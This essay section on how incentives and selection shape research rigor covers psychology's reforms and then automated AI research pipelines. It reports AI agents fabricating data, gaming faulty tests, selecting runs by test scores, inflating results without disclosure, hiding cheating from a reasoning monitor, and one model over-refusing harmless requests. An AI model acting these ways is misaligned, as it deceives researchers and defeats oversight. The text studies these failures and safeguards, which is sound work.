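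### Why psychology's results got stronger

Changes in what gets rewarded may be one reason for the trend since 2011. Bogdan found that top journals used to publish slightly weaker results than other journals but now publish stronger ones. Articles with mostly strong p-values also get about 22% more citations than articles with mostly fragile ones. Citations can't be the whole cause, because stronger results were already cited more before the reforms, though their advantage has since grown.

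Positive results are still rewarded. O'Mahony found that papers with more supported hypotheses got more citations, even among registered reports. Psychologists may therefore now be rewarded more for strong positive results than for weak ones, and still least for negative results. This resembles the stricter significance threshold in simulations by Fitzpatrick and colleagues, which led simulated researchers to put more effort into each study but didn't stop them from running multiple tests.

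Direct payment for replication came too late to explain why samples in psychology began growing. *How Research Funders Can Support Replication* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) reports that the Dutch Research Council was the first national funder to offer replication grants, only ten years ago.

Norms also changed. Beginning around 2012, widely reported failures to replicate famous findings made small samples embarrassing, which Cohen's warnings had not done. This change in norms is hard to separate from changes in rewards, because the people who adopt a new norm also review papers and sit on hiring committees.

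A less flattering possibility is that data became easier to collect. Bogdan notes that websites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific made large samples much easier to recruit. In a model like Higginson and Munafò's, easier recruitment makes larger samples the better choice for a career, because setting up each study still takes the same resources. Statistical power would then rise even if rewards and norms stayed the same, and labs might be no more careful in their analyses.

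Cheap recruitment could explain the especially large increase in sample sizes in social psychology, where many studies can run online. It is a weaker explanation for the growth in developmental and clinical psychology, where recruiting participants costs more. The explanation could be tested by tracking studies that can't move online, such as those with infants or brain scanners. If their samples grew as fast as samples elsewhere, cheap recruitment could not be the main cause.

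The mix of research may also have shifted. Surveys tend to produce stronger p-values than experiments on memory or hormones, so psychology's results would look stronger if researchers ran more surveys. Every branch improved, so a shift between branches is an unlikely explanation, but researchers could have moved toward easier topics within each branch. Psychology also had an unusually public crisis, so its recovery, if it is one, may not extend to other fields.

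The fall in fragile results and the growth in samples are good evidence that psychology studies have gained statistical power. The evidence that labs have a lower false positive rate is weaker, since greater power alone could explain most of the change in p-values. The gain in power contradicts a strong reading of the 2016 paper, in which existing incentives necessarily degrade science, but not its narrower claim about what happens when nothing counteracts those incentives.

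### Telling selection from deliberate response

None of these trends shows whether methods spread because successful labs produced more students and imitators, or because scientists saw which methods were rewarded and adopted them. In social psychology, the median sample size nearly tripled in about ten years. If researchers run a lab for 30 years on average, only about 29% of labs are replaced in a decade. Even if every new lab used very large samples, the median would rise only to what had been the 70th percentile, unless the new labs published far more than the old ones. The near-tripling therefore suggests that many established researchers changed their own habits.

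That makes inheritance from supervisor to student an unlikely main cause, but it doesn't rule out imitation of successful colleagues, which can happen quickly.

Separating the two processes would take records that link supervisors to their students, along with a measure of each lab's methods. Selection requires that students' methods resemble their supervisors' more than those of other labs in the same specialty. It also requires that labs with certain methods place more students in research jobs because of those methods, and not only because of a famous name. Researchers could then divide the change in a field's average practice into two parts:

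total change = change within existing labs + change from labs closing and new ones opening

Deliberate response and imitation would both appear in the first part, and inheritance in the second. To tell imitation from deliberate response, researchers would need to know whom each lab copied. They could check, for instance, whether labs adopt a method after a successful colleague does, even when no journal or funder has changed its rules. A reform that starts on a known date would also help, because scientists who respond to it should change within their own careers, and those it doesn't affect should not.

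The closest thing to such evidence comes from combining two findings. Smaldino and McElreath cite data showing that graduates of a few elite universities fill most new tenure-track posts. Bogdan found that researchers at the highest-ranked universities publish the weakest p-values. The share of fragile p-values is about 3.5 percentage points higher at the top-ranked university than at the one ranked 1,000th, a gap more than half the size of the improvement since 2011. If students keep their supervisors' habits, the universities that train the most future professors are spreading weaker methods.

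But about two thirds of that link reflects the subjects elite universities choose, which tend to be expensive to study and to involve subtle effects. Employers may also hire their graduates for the university's name, regardless of the methods they learned. Results became stronger across psychology while the gap between universities stayed about the same, so if hiring from elite universities does spread weaker methods, something else has more than offset that.

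## What automated research pipelines reward

Human labs take years to train the people who carry on their methods. An automated research pipeline, in which AI agents choose questions, run experiments and write up the results, can finish a study in hours. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, which comes up with ideas, writes and runs the code, then writes and reviews the paper. One of its papers passed the first round of peer review for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) reports that another system, FARS, completed 100 papers in 228 hours at an average cost of $1,040. If each paper were one round of selection and copying, FARS would go through 100 rounds in less than ten days.

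### What a pipeline keeps and copies

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examined how two open-source systems decide which work to continue. Agent Laboratory scores each experiment between 0 and 1 and builds its next attempt on the one with the highest score. The AI Scientist v2 explores a tree of experiments and picks the most promising experiment to develop further or write up.

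Both systems meet the three conditions for natural selection that Smaldino and McElreath listed for human labs. Runs differ in their methods, the methods affect the score, and later runs inherit the plan and code of the run that scored best. Selection also happens at other levels:

| What gets copied | What usually decides whether it survives | How far a change spreads |
|---|---|---|
| A run, with its plan and code | The pipeline's own score | Later runs in the same project |
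| A prompt | The operator's opinion of the results | Every later run that uses the prompt |
| Another agent's work in a shared record | An "accepted" label, or simply being visible | Every agent that reads the record |
| An agent (a model with its tools and instructions) | Benchmark scores, cost and users' experience | Every project that adopts the agent |
| Model weights (the numbers that training adjusts) | Reward during training | Every copy of the model |

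In the 2016 model, one lab in a hundred changes at a time. When a developer updates an AI model's weights, every agent that runs on the new version changes at once. Both bad habits and corrections can therefore reach all of these agents without spreading from one to the next.

### When the honest answer is that the task failed

Careful work takes human labs more time, and extra checks take an AI agent more computing time. An honest agent may also have to leave a task unfinished if the task can't be done. SciIntegrity-Bench tests this situation with 33 research tasks written by Yang and colleagues. Each has a hidden defect that makes honest completion impossible, such as a data file with column headings but no data. An agent should stop and explain the problem.

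They gave the tasks to seven language models, for a total of 231 runs, and checked the reports and logs themselves. In 15.6% of runs, the agent committed misconduct, such as inventing data without saying so. In another 18.6%, the work was flawed but not dishonest. The best model committed misconduct in one of 33 tasks and the worst in 12.

The problems were concentrated in a few kinds of task, each of which accounts for 21 runs:

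| What the agent had to do | Misconduct | Misconduct or flawed work |
|---|---|---|
| Obey a rule about tools or procedure | 33% | 95% |
| Report that data were missing | 33% | 81% |
| Leave gaps in a procedure unfilled, or flag them | 24% | 62% |
| Avoid treating a correlation as a cause | 19% | 52% |
| Choose representative benchmarks | 5% | 5% |
| Keep test data out of the tuning process | 0% | 0% |
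| Report unfavorable metrics as well as favorable ones | 0% | 0% |

The agents followed well-known rules of data analysis but were bad at stopping. Since every task contained a trap, the 34.2% figure does not estimate how often agents go wrong in ordinary research.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether the agents' instructions were to blame. The standard prompt forbade them to stop, ask for clarification or report failure. In the tasks with missing data, removing those instructions made agents more honest about inventing data but hardly less likely to do it. Agents invented data without disclosing it in 20.6% of 63 runs under the standard prompt and 3.2% without those instructions, while the share of runs in which they completed the report with synthetic data went from 57% to 56%. The paper also states that every model generated data in all of these tasks, but its own counts contradict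 this.

There is less evidence on null results, where the experiment works but finds no effect, than on impossible tasks. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, researchers tried four ideas with a team of six agents. Three of the ideas failed, and one recurring problem was that agents declared success despite obvious failures. Yang and colleagues describe a similar case in which an error in the data made measured flame speeds jump in a way that violated known physics. The agent noticed the jump but never considered a measurement error. Instead, it split the data there, fitted a curve to the clean part and presented the jump as evidence of two kinds of combustion.

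The operator of a pipeline could give null results full credit, which human science can't do without persuading thousands of journals and hiring committees. But a pipeline's null results may come from broken code. In Beel and colleagues' evaluation of The AI Scientist, summarized by Liu and colleagues, five of 12 proposed experiments failed because of coding errors, and four of the seven papers from the rest contained wrong or invented numbers. Bugs often produce null results, so giving null results full credit would reward bugs, much as it rewards small studies in the model by Tiokhin and colleagues. The operator could guard against this by planting a known effect in the data and crediting a null result only if the same code detects the planted effect.

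### Detecting flaws from the paper or from the records

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) tested how well a reader can detect flaws in an agent's research from the paper alone. *The more you automate, the less you see*, the journal version of their audit, looked for four flaws: choosing easy benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, misusing metrics, and reporting only the best of many results.

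The auditor, itself a language model, judged a set of projects, half of which contained a flaw. The researchers had planted some of the flaws. The auditor was right 53.7% of the time when it saw only the finished paper, compared with 50% for guessing, and 81.5% of the time when it also saw the logs and code.

These results and the audit's second accuracy measure imply that the auditor flagged roughly 34% of flawed projects and 26% of sound ones when it saw only the paper. With the full records, it flagged about 79% of flawed projects and 16% of sound ones.

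Whether the auditor sees the records could decide which pipelines spread. Suppose a careless pipeline produces 2.5 times as many papers as a careful one, the same lead the careless lab had in the 2016 model. Suppose also, for simplicity, that all of its papers are flawed and none of the careful pipeline's are. If a journal rejects every paper the auditor flags, and the auditor sees only the papers, the careless pipeline still publishes about 2.2 times as many as the careful one. If the auditor also sees the records, the careless pipeline publishes about 0.6 times as many, so selection on output favors the careful one.

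Automated pipelines are easier to check than human labs because software can record every command an agent runs, while reviewers of a registered report can't watch a lab take its measurements. Luo and colleagues therefore want journals to require complete logs for research that AI systems carry out on their own.

Records help less if agents can write or edit them. Yang and colleagues found that some agents invented evidence along with their results. One agent, asked to turn an incomplete laboratory notebook into a full procedure, filled the gaps with specific centrifuge speeds and solvents, and attributed them to a comparison with the literature that it had never made. The researchers also tried using language models to do the scoring, but the models' accuracy stayed below 85% even when they had checklists and the full record of a run. Logs should be harder to fake if the surrounding software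 writes them and the agent can't edit them.

Automated reviewers have accepted fabricated papers, according to Liu and colleagues.

### Choosing which hypotheses to test

Stewart and Plotkin's careful labs prosper because they can tell strong hypotheses from weak ones. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI models can do something similar with proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored model-written proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals that the researchers felt confident about and whose scores differed by at least two points out of five.

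The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance even though they are among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents, so doing well on those tests doesn't clearly make a model better at this task.

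A rough calculation shows what these percentages could mean for rigor. Suppose one hypothesis in ten is true, and an agent compares two at random and tests the one it prefers. If exactly one of them is true, the agent picks it with probability a. The base rate among the hypotheses it tests is then

b² + 2b(1 − b)a

The base rate rises from 10% to 11.8% when a is 0.6, and to 14.9% when a is 0.77. In Stewart and Plotkin's model, this gain can make extra care worthwhile only if careful work can bring the false positive rate below about 2% in the first case and 5% in the second, even before counting the time that care takes. An agent could raise the base rate further by comparing more than two hypotheses. But the calculation also assumes that picking the proposal experts prefer is the same as picking the true hypothesis, and TASTE doesn't test that.

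The experts often disagreed, with an estimated agreement of only 53% before they discussed the proposals. Some of the disagreement came from misreading, but some was about how well particular techniques would work. AI safety may therefore not yet have theory that lets humans or machines tell good ideas from bad ones very well.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) instead judges AI research proposals by comparing them with the papers researchers went on to write. Six models used the literature up to 2025 to generate more than 90,000 proposals in four research areas, and the human papers came from 2026. The proposals covered the same tasks and methods as those papers but rarely the same concrete approaches. In blind reviews by experts, the AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. AI ideas that matched no human paper did worst, so the models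 were probably not finding good opportunities that people had missed.

A score that depends on presentation would therefore miss most of the difference between good and bad proposals. This matters more as ideas become easier to generate, because a pipeline that produces ideas faster than it can test them has to select which to test.

### How cheating spreads between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied what agents copy from one another. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. In 17 preregistered experiments, 20,111 agents worked on programming problems in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions told agents not to write code tailored to the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. An agent counted as cheating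 if it made the faulty test pass.

Agents in teams could open a record of their teammates' earlier code, with each submission labeled "accepted" or "rejected". Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model:

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, almost always rejecting it | 34% |

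Agents cheated more often when they knew what earned credit, even with an explicit rule against cheating and no earlier cheating to copy. With an empty record, 30 of 68 agents cheated after learning that the system accepts any code that passes the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 who weren't told this.

The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the agents that then saw those cheats also cheated. In another experiment, Vaid added a note to the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the agent responsible. This reduced copying only from 96% to 68%.

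In Vaid's experiments, a cheat could spread even after it had lost its credit, because other agents could still see it. One likely reason they copied it is that honest code always failed, so the cheat was the only example in the record of code that passed. The models of human science don't include this possibility. In the 2016 model, a failed replication protects rigor because it takes away a lab's credit, and newcomers don't copy labs without credit. Removing rejected cheats from the record might help, but Vaid didn't test this.

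Warnings worked better than rejection if they came early. After an honest teammate had posted a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record didn't label the cheat, compared with 82% when the record already showed it as accepted.

Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256, where each saw the code of six neighbors, and planted one agent that always cheated. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The overall cheating rate rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings.

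Susceptibility varied greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so a model's behavior in one setting may not predict its behavior in another. All of the tasks were also programming problems where honest work could not pass, and agents have less reason to copy a cheat when honest work can pass.

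### Keeping the best of many runs

Careless methods can spread even if agents don't copy one another, because the pipeline selects which runs to continue. Machine-learning researchers normally divide their data into three parts. They fit a method on the training data, compare versions of it on the validation data, and use the test data only once, at the end. If they choose the version with the best test score, the score they report is partly due to luck.

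Luo and colleagues checked whether the two systems choose in this way. For each of 20 projects, they took five runs that ranked in the same order on all three parts of the data. They then reversed the test scores, so that the run with the best training and validation results had the worst test score. A system that ignored test scores would have kept making the same choices. The table shows how often each system picked each run:

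| Rank in training and validation | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | The AI Scientist v2, original scores | The AI Scientist v2, test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8% | 20.5% | 8% | 1% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3% | 15% | 2.5% | 15% |
| 5 (worst) | 1% | 10% | 0% | 49% |

Both systems used the test scores, and The AI Scientist v2 relied on them heavily. But Luo and colleagues looked for agents that trained on test data and found none. As in the 2016 model, selection can produce misleading results even if nobody doing the research breaks the rules.

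Suppose a method has no advantage but has a 5% chance of looking successful by luck in any one run. If a pipeline tries it five times and reports the best run, the chance of a false success is 23%. With 20 runs it is 64%, and with 100 it is over 99%. The pipeline's false positive rate therefore depends on how many runs it makes and how it chooses between them, even if each run is done carefully.

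Keeping the best run also favors careless runs over careful ones, just as copying only the top labs favors careless labs. In another experiment, Luo and colleagues randomly changed 20% or 30% of the labels in the test data, so no valid method was likely to score much above 80% or 70%, respectively. In four of 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported scores between 97% and 100% after replacing the data with its own or using only part of them. It did not always disclose this in its papers.

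If a fifth of runs have inflated scores like these, the best score from five runs is inflated 67% of the time, and the best from ten runs 89%.

These runs also show how a pipeline can change its method in one large step. Stewart and Plotkin's rigorous state is stable under small changes in effort but not under a drop straight to minimum effort. Human labs may rarely make such a drop, since people keep their training and have colleagues who would object. An agent can use a few lines of code to replace a dataset, and its score goes from below 80% to 100% without passing through any level that would be worse for it. A rigorous state that is stable for human labs may therefore be unstable for a pipeline.

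A pipeline's rigor can also improve in large steps. In SciIntegrity-Bench, deleting a few instructions from a prompt reduced undisclosed fabrication from 20.6% to 3.2%. So an operator who wants more careful work from a pipeline doesn't have to wait for better habits to spread.

### Work with an exact check

Some research has a check that careless work can't pass. A proof assistant, for example, is software that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the ones before. An agent that submits a thousand bad proofs earns no credit for them. In the notation of the earlier models, the false positive rate is practically zero however careful the agent is, so the expected credit per attempt is just bW.

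Selection on output still favors speed in this case. With the numbers from the 2016 model, a lab at minimal effort would publish 0.08 findings per step and a careful lab 0.05, so effort would fall. But because of the check, every published finding would be true.

The software can't check whether the formal statement means what its author thinks it does, or whether the theorem is worth proving. People still have to judge both, and agents can still gain from making a result look more important than it is.

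An automatic check can give clear answers and still be wrong. In Vaid's experiments, one of the automatic tests was faulty, so the system accepted cheats and rejected every correct solution. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes tests that the agents can't see.

Benchmarks can also work well as a score when they measure what the operator wants. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents propose training methods and data to reduce ten kinds of failure in AI models, such as deception and flattery, that public benchmarks already measure. The agents had to improve scores on several safety benchmarks at once while largely preserving the models' general abilities, which makes it harder to raise one score by making everything else worse. The agents' strongest methods significantly reduced the targeted failures, and the improvements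 generalized.

No such benchmark exists for judging which safety proposal to pursue, so Baig and colleagues had to rely on researchers' opinions. The same field can therefore contain some work where selection on output does little harm and other work where agents gain mainly by persuading a reviewer.

### Flawed output and lasting decay

Most of this evidence shows that agents often produce flawed work. It doesn't show decay, which would mean that selection makes their work worse from one generation to the next. SciIntegrity-Bench tested each model as released, so we can't tell from its results whether selection made the models more careless, more careful, or neither.

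Luo and colleagues come closer, because they measured the selection step and found that it favors high test scores even when other evidence contradicts those scores. But they looked at one choice at a time and didn't follow the winning runs to see whether later runs became less rigorous.

Vaid's results suggest that agents that copy cheating don't always keep doing it. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents whose first record was empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure fell to 39%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. Vaid leaves open whether a cheat would have lasting effects if it entered a shared memory or the data used to train the next model.

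Decay seems most plausible in training, which repeatedly strengthens whatever earns reward. Vaid cites several studies in which models that learned to cheat on some tasks during training also cheated on unrelated ones. Vaid also cites Baker and colleagues (2025), who added a monitor that read the models' written reasoning and penalized signs of cheating. Under strong optimization, the models kept cheating but stopped revealing it in their reasoning. These were coding agents, not research pipelines, but the result is a warning for anyone who plans to include audits in a score. An auditor who finds 79% of flaws today may find fewer once agents earn rewards for passing the audit.

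Decay would be much easier to test directly in a pipeline than in human science. Researchers could run two copies of a pipeline for many generations on a puzzle with a known maximum score, like the one Luo and colleagues used. One copy would keep the runs with the highest reported scores, and the other would keep runs at random. They would then compare each copy's reported scores with its performance on data that neither copy could see. If the gap grew only in the copy that kept the highest scores, selection would be the cause.

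## Whether institutions for research agents can make rigor pay

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) compared populations of AI agents under selection with one that was not, although the agents did arithmetic instead of research. The experiment gave twenty copies of one language model an arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. The copies differed only in their written instructions. In two versions of the market, every answer earned 100 units of currency. When an agent went bankrupt, its replacement got a rewritten version of the instructions of one of the five most profitable agents. The agents never learned how the market paid them. The table gives averages over ten runs of each version. Tokens are the units of text a model writes, so more tokens mean more working.

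| Rule | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per problem, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Agents pay 500 for each wrong answer | 37%, 94% | 312, 443 |
| Agents pay 1 for each token | 37%, 10% | 309, 160 |
| No payments, and random agents are replaced | 38%, 67% | 310, 383 |

Careful work uses more tokens, so selecting for answers that used fewer tokens also removed the care in the second market, even though nobody rewarded errors. The same process lowers effort in the 2016 model. Accuracy seemed to rise in the third market too, perhaps because rewriting tends to make instructions more thorough, but with only ten runs the rise was not statistically significant.

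Selection can therefore raise accuracy if errors are expensive enough. But Pilgrim and colleagues knew the right answer to every problem and fined every error immediately. Suppose a market charged for tokens and fined errors, but checked only some of the answers. On each problem, agents like the final ones in the first market would write 283 more tokens than those in the second, and would avoid 420 units in fines if the market checked every answer. The fines avoided would exceed the cost of the extra tokens only if the market checked more than about two thirds of the answers. A larger fine would reduce that share, but research has no answer key, so someone has to check the work, and checkers have their own incentives.

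### Authors and reviewers who adapt to each other

Liu and colleagues model authors and reviewers. Authors choose between acceptance-oriented work, designed to please reviewers, and exploratory work, whose reception is less certain. Reviewers choose between careful assessment and quick assessment, which relies on superficial signals such as presentation. Humans or machines could do any of this work.

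Let x be the share of authors doing acceptance-oriented work and y the share of reviews that are quick. Two differences in payoff drive the model:

advantage of acceptance-oriented work = u₀ + u₁y

advantage of quick review = z₀ + z₁x

(The paper writes the four constants as α, β, γ and κ.) Whichever practice pays better spreads within its group. Liu and colleagues' main example uses these numbers, with an acceptance worth 1 to the author:

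| | Cost to produce | Chance of acceptance, careful review | Chance of acceptance, quick review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance-oriented work | 0.1 | 45% | 65% |
| Exploratory work | 0.2 | 65% | 45% |

If all review is careful, authors get a payoff of 0.35 from acceptance-oriented work and 0.45 from exploratory work. If all review is quick, they get 0.55 and 0.25. The advantage of acceptance-oriented work is therefore −0.1 + 0.4y, where y is the share of reviews that are quick, so it has the higher payoff once more than a quarter of reviews are quick. For reviewers, the example sets the advantage of quick over careful review at −0.2 + 0.4x, where x is the share of authors doing acceptance-oriented work, so quick review has the higher payoff once more than half of authors do such work. These numbers are illustrative, and Liu and colleagues did not estimate them from any real conference.

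The model has two stable states if u₀ and z₀ are negative while u₀ + u₁ and z₀ + z₁ are positive. These conditions mean that each practice is more rewarding than its alternative when the other group has fully adopted the matching practice. Exploratory work and careful review then sustain each other, as do acceptance-oriented work and quick review.

A community below both thresholds moves to the careful state, and one above both moves to the quick state. If it is above only one, the outcome depends on whether authors or reviewers adapt faster. Under the paper's equations, a community where 40% of authors do acceptance-oriented work recovers if fewer than about 34% of its reviews are quick. If reviewers adapt four times as fast, that limit rises to about 44%. But reviewers who adapt faster make things worse when most authors already do acceptance-oriented work, because they switch to quick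 review sooner.

Both states have a 65% acceptance rate, so counting papers couldn't distinguish them. If an accepted exploratory paper is worth 1 to science and an acceptance-oriented one 0.6, the quick state produces 40% less value. Those values are a separate assumption, and with 1.2 instead of 0.6 the quick state would be better. The model also has no false positives, so it bears on rigor only to the extent that careful review keeps wrong results out.

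### More papers for each reviewer

Reviewers' incentives depend on how many papers authors submit, because quick review saves time on every paper. A reviewer with more papers to judge can save more time this way, while in the model the reviewer's private benefit from being accurate stays the same. If acceptance-oriented papers are easy to produce and therefore numerous, their spread increases the extra time that careful review takes.

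A growing research community doesn't necessarily overload its reviewers. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Science Utopia*, simulated academic communities in which language-model agents chose topics, reviewed papers and applied for grants. When only the number of researchers grew, each active reviewer still had about two reviews to do, because the newcomers reviewed as well. Letting authors resubmit rejected papers raised the load to 6.64 reviews per active reviewer. An agent that writes papers but doesn't review would also raise the load, because, like resubmission, it adds submissions without adding reviewers.

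Faster production can also destroy the careful state directly. In another of Liu and colleagues' examples, acceptance-oriented authors submit two papers in the time an exploratory author submits one. Even if all reviewers are careful and reject more than half of the acceptance-oriented authors' papers, their payoff is 2 × (0.45 − 0.1) = 0.70, compared with 0.45 for exploratory authors.

Better reviewing can't solve this, because researchers gain most from acceptance-oriented work even when reviewing is as good as the model allows. A submission fee could solve it if the fee were more than a quarter of the value of an acceptance. But a community might not want a fee, because acceptance-oriented work can produce more total value. If an acceptance-oriented paper is worth 0.6, doubling the number of such papers gives a total value of 0.78 per researcher, compared with 0.65 in the careful state,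 although the average accepted paper is worth less. Similarly, careless labs in the 2016 model publish more true findings than careful ones.

### Partial and temporary reform

Suppose an institution pays outside experts to assess a share of submissions carefully, and their verdict is final. Authors stop doing acceptance-oriented work only when they face quick review less than a quarter of the time. If all ordinary review is quick, these audits must therefore cover more than 75% of submissions. The institution could instead pay reviewers extra for careful work, and that payment has to exceed 0.2 when all authors do acceptance-oriented work.

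The quick state would remain stable even if an institution both audited half of submissions and paid reviewers 0.1. In the 2019 model, the effects of publishing negative results and improving peer review could add up because both changed the same lab's payoff. Here, auditing and reviewer pay act on different groups, and neither group gains by changing its behavior first.

Partial measures can still help a community recover if it hasn't declined too far. Together, these two raise the authors' threshold from 25% to 50% quick reviews, and the reviewers' threshold from 50% to 75% acceptance-oriented work. A community with 70% acceptance-oriented authors and 45% quick reviews would recover, because it is above both old thresholds but below both new ones.

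Temporary support can have lasting effects for the same reason that a single large push can in Stewart and Plotkin's model. Liu and colleagues start a community with 80% acceptance-oriented authors and 80% quick reviews, and pay careful reviewers 0.3. If the payment lasts 43 units of model time, the community goes on to the careful state without it. If it ends sooner, the community slides back. (A unit of model time doesn't correspond to any number of months.)

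An institution that judged the policy by what authors were submitting would probably cancel it too early. In a calculation from the equations, quick reviews fall steadily, to about 2% by the time the payment can safely stop. But acceptance-oriented work keeps spreading until quick reviews drop below a quarter, by which point about 97% of authors are doing it. Almost 90% still are when the payment can stop.

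The model's most important assumption is that each group's behavior changes the other's incentives enough to matter. Liu and colleagues say that nobody has measured either effect. A conference could measure them by sending the same papers to careful and quick reviewers, and recording how reviewers' checking changes when they have more papers to assess.

### Paying for research before the results exist

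Some designers have tried to remove the reward for pleasing results. *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes Research City, an operating community of about ten thousand AI research agents. A few hundred of them are principal investigators, who belong to labs and each direct about a hundred other agents during a funded project. The only scarce resource is computing time. A human, called the mayor, announces a topic and a budget. Principal investigators decide whether to propose a project, and three AI judges score each proposal for its method, value and boldness.

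The labs receive computing time before they have results, and they don't lose any of it if a result is negative. Agents called skeptics can win grants to replicate or refute earlier findings. They never exchange messages with the agents whose work they check.

Labs submitted about 150 proposals, and a few tens won grants. The mayor's first topic was improving the pretraining of language models, and the labs converged on "growth", which means training a small model and then enlarging it instead of training a large one from scratch. One lab found a small gain but couldn't say whether to count the computing used to train the small model. Another lab then rebuilt the experiment with that computing included and reported that growth reached the same quality with about 30% less computing.

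That lab repeated each version three times, and the gap between the methods was nearly a hundred times larger than the variation among its models trained from scratch, so the gap is unlikely to be due to luck in a single run. But several labs that had no contact with each other tested the claim and did not all agree. The disagreement could come from differences in experimental setup or from mistakes. The mayor has opened a new call to settle it.

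Open disagreement is a better sign than uniform agreement would have been, because these labs could report that a claim had failed without losing money. They also reported a failed numerical prediction and two failed remedies for a demographic bias. In a worse episode, one agent looked through the jobs running on the shared computers, mistook another lab's experiment for its own earlier work and cited the experiment's results.

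None of this shows that the design makes agents more rigorous. Asaria and colleagues report only a few rounds, with no comparison group and no outside review of the papers. They also chose which episodes to describe.

Like registered reports, the design changes the credit a negative result gets, but reputation could bring publication bias back. Labs gain reputation from successful projects, and the designers can choose to show judges each lab's reputation. They haven't decided whether a well-executed negative result counts as a success. If it doesn't, labs with positive results will win more grants.

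The design also still rewards quantity, because a lab that submits more proposals has more chances to win. Agents can write proposals with little effort, and one small call drew almost a hundred. In a larger pool, a proposal can stand out to the judges because it is well presented. Asaria and colleagues suggest an application cost or a limit on proposals per lab.

### Paying for successful reproductions

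Oyama, Sakurai and Kashima (2026), in *MACC*, propose rewarding agents for checking results after they are in. Agents from different organizations would work on the same data and post their models, settings and scores to a shared board. When one agent reproduced another's result, both would earn a reward. This would give agents a reason to document their own work and check each other's. The proposal has no results so far.

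Paying checkers only when they confirm a finding favors those who confirm false ones. In the opening example, 80 of 125 published findings are true. A careful checker with a power of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.05 confirms 53% of them all. A careless checker with the same power and a false positive rate of 0.67, the end point of the 2016 model, confirms 75%, so it earns about 42% more per attempt, before counting any time it saves. In the human replication models, checkers at least earned the same amount whatever they found.

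This problem shrinks if reproducing a result means running the same code with the same settings, because other agents can repeat the run and expose a false report. But rerunning the code misses many errors. For example, if test data leaked into training, the rerun will reproduce the inflated score. Oyama and colleagues also name collusion between the two agents as a risk, and the shared reward gives them a motive. Liu and colleagues suggest rewarding a successful reproduction and a decisive counterexample equally, with independent adjudicators deciding which one an agent has produced.

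Without such payment, agents may hardly check each other. *Scientific Liquidity Agents* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) simulated two communities of 10 and 18 agents, which published 68 and 274 papers but recorded no successful replication. The paper concludes from this that verification is the bottleneck in research.

The low number of attempts supports that conclusion better than the failures do. No agent in the smaller community chose to replicate anything, and agents in the larger one did so in 11 of 3,600 actions. Only six of these attempts had a recorded outcome, and all six failed. The simulation decided each outcome at random, with a probability of success that depended on the simulated paper's clarity, the agent's programming skill and whether the two were in the same field. By the study's estimate of those probabilities, which range from zero to 32%, there was about a 37% chance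 that all six would fail. The simulated papers were database records with no content, so the outcomes could not depend on whether a finding was true. To study rigor with this simulation, researchers would have to give each finding a truth value and let it affect the replication.

### Competing on a protected score

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), whose agents worked on the measured safety failures mentioned earlier, still selected for output but tried to make it hard to fake. Each team of five agents worked on one failure. A leaderboard ranked every training method by its score, and agents could read and extend each other's code. Rigor declines under these conditions in the 2016 model, so the result depended on how well the researchers protected the score.

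| How an agent could gain without fixing the failure | Safeguard |
|---|---|
| Improve on one benchmark only | The score is the geometric mean of three to five benchmarks, so it is zero if any of them fails to improve |
| Fit the model to the test questions | A separate program runs the tests, and the agents never see the questions |
| Damage the model's other abilities | The evaluator rejects models that do clearly worse on general tests |
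| Invent a rationale after seeing the results | The agent describes its method in a short paper that it can't change later |
| Break the rules in the code | Another AI model reads the code before training starts |

Chen and colleagues checked whether the improvements were real using an additional benchmark that the agents did not know about. For all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on this benchmark. When they gave one team only a single benchmark to improve on, the team's best method closed 71% of the gap to a perfect score on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks for the same failure, it closed 2% of the gap on one and widened the gap by 12% on the other.

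The rejections also kept selection from favoring a model that had become safer partly by refusing harmless requests. In a larger run on ten failures at once, this model had the highest score, 48, more than twice the eventual winner's 22, but the evaluator rejected it because of those refusals.

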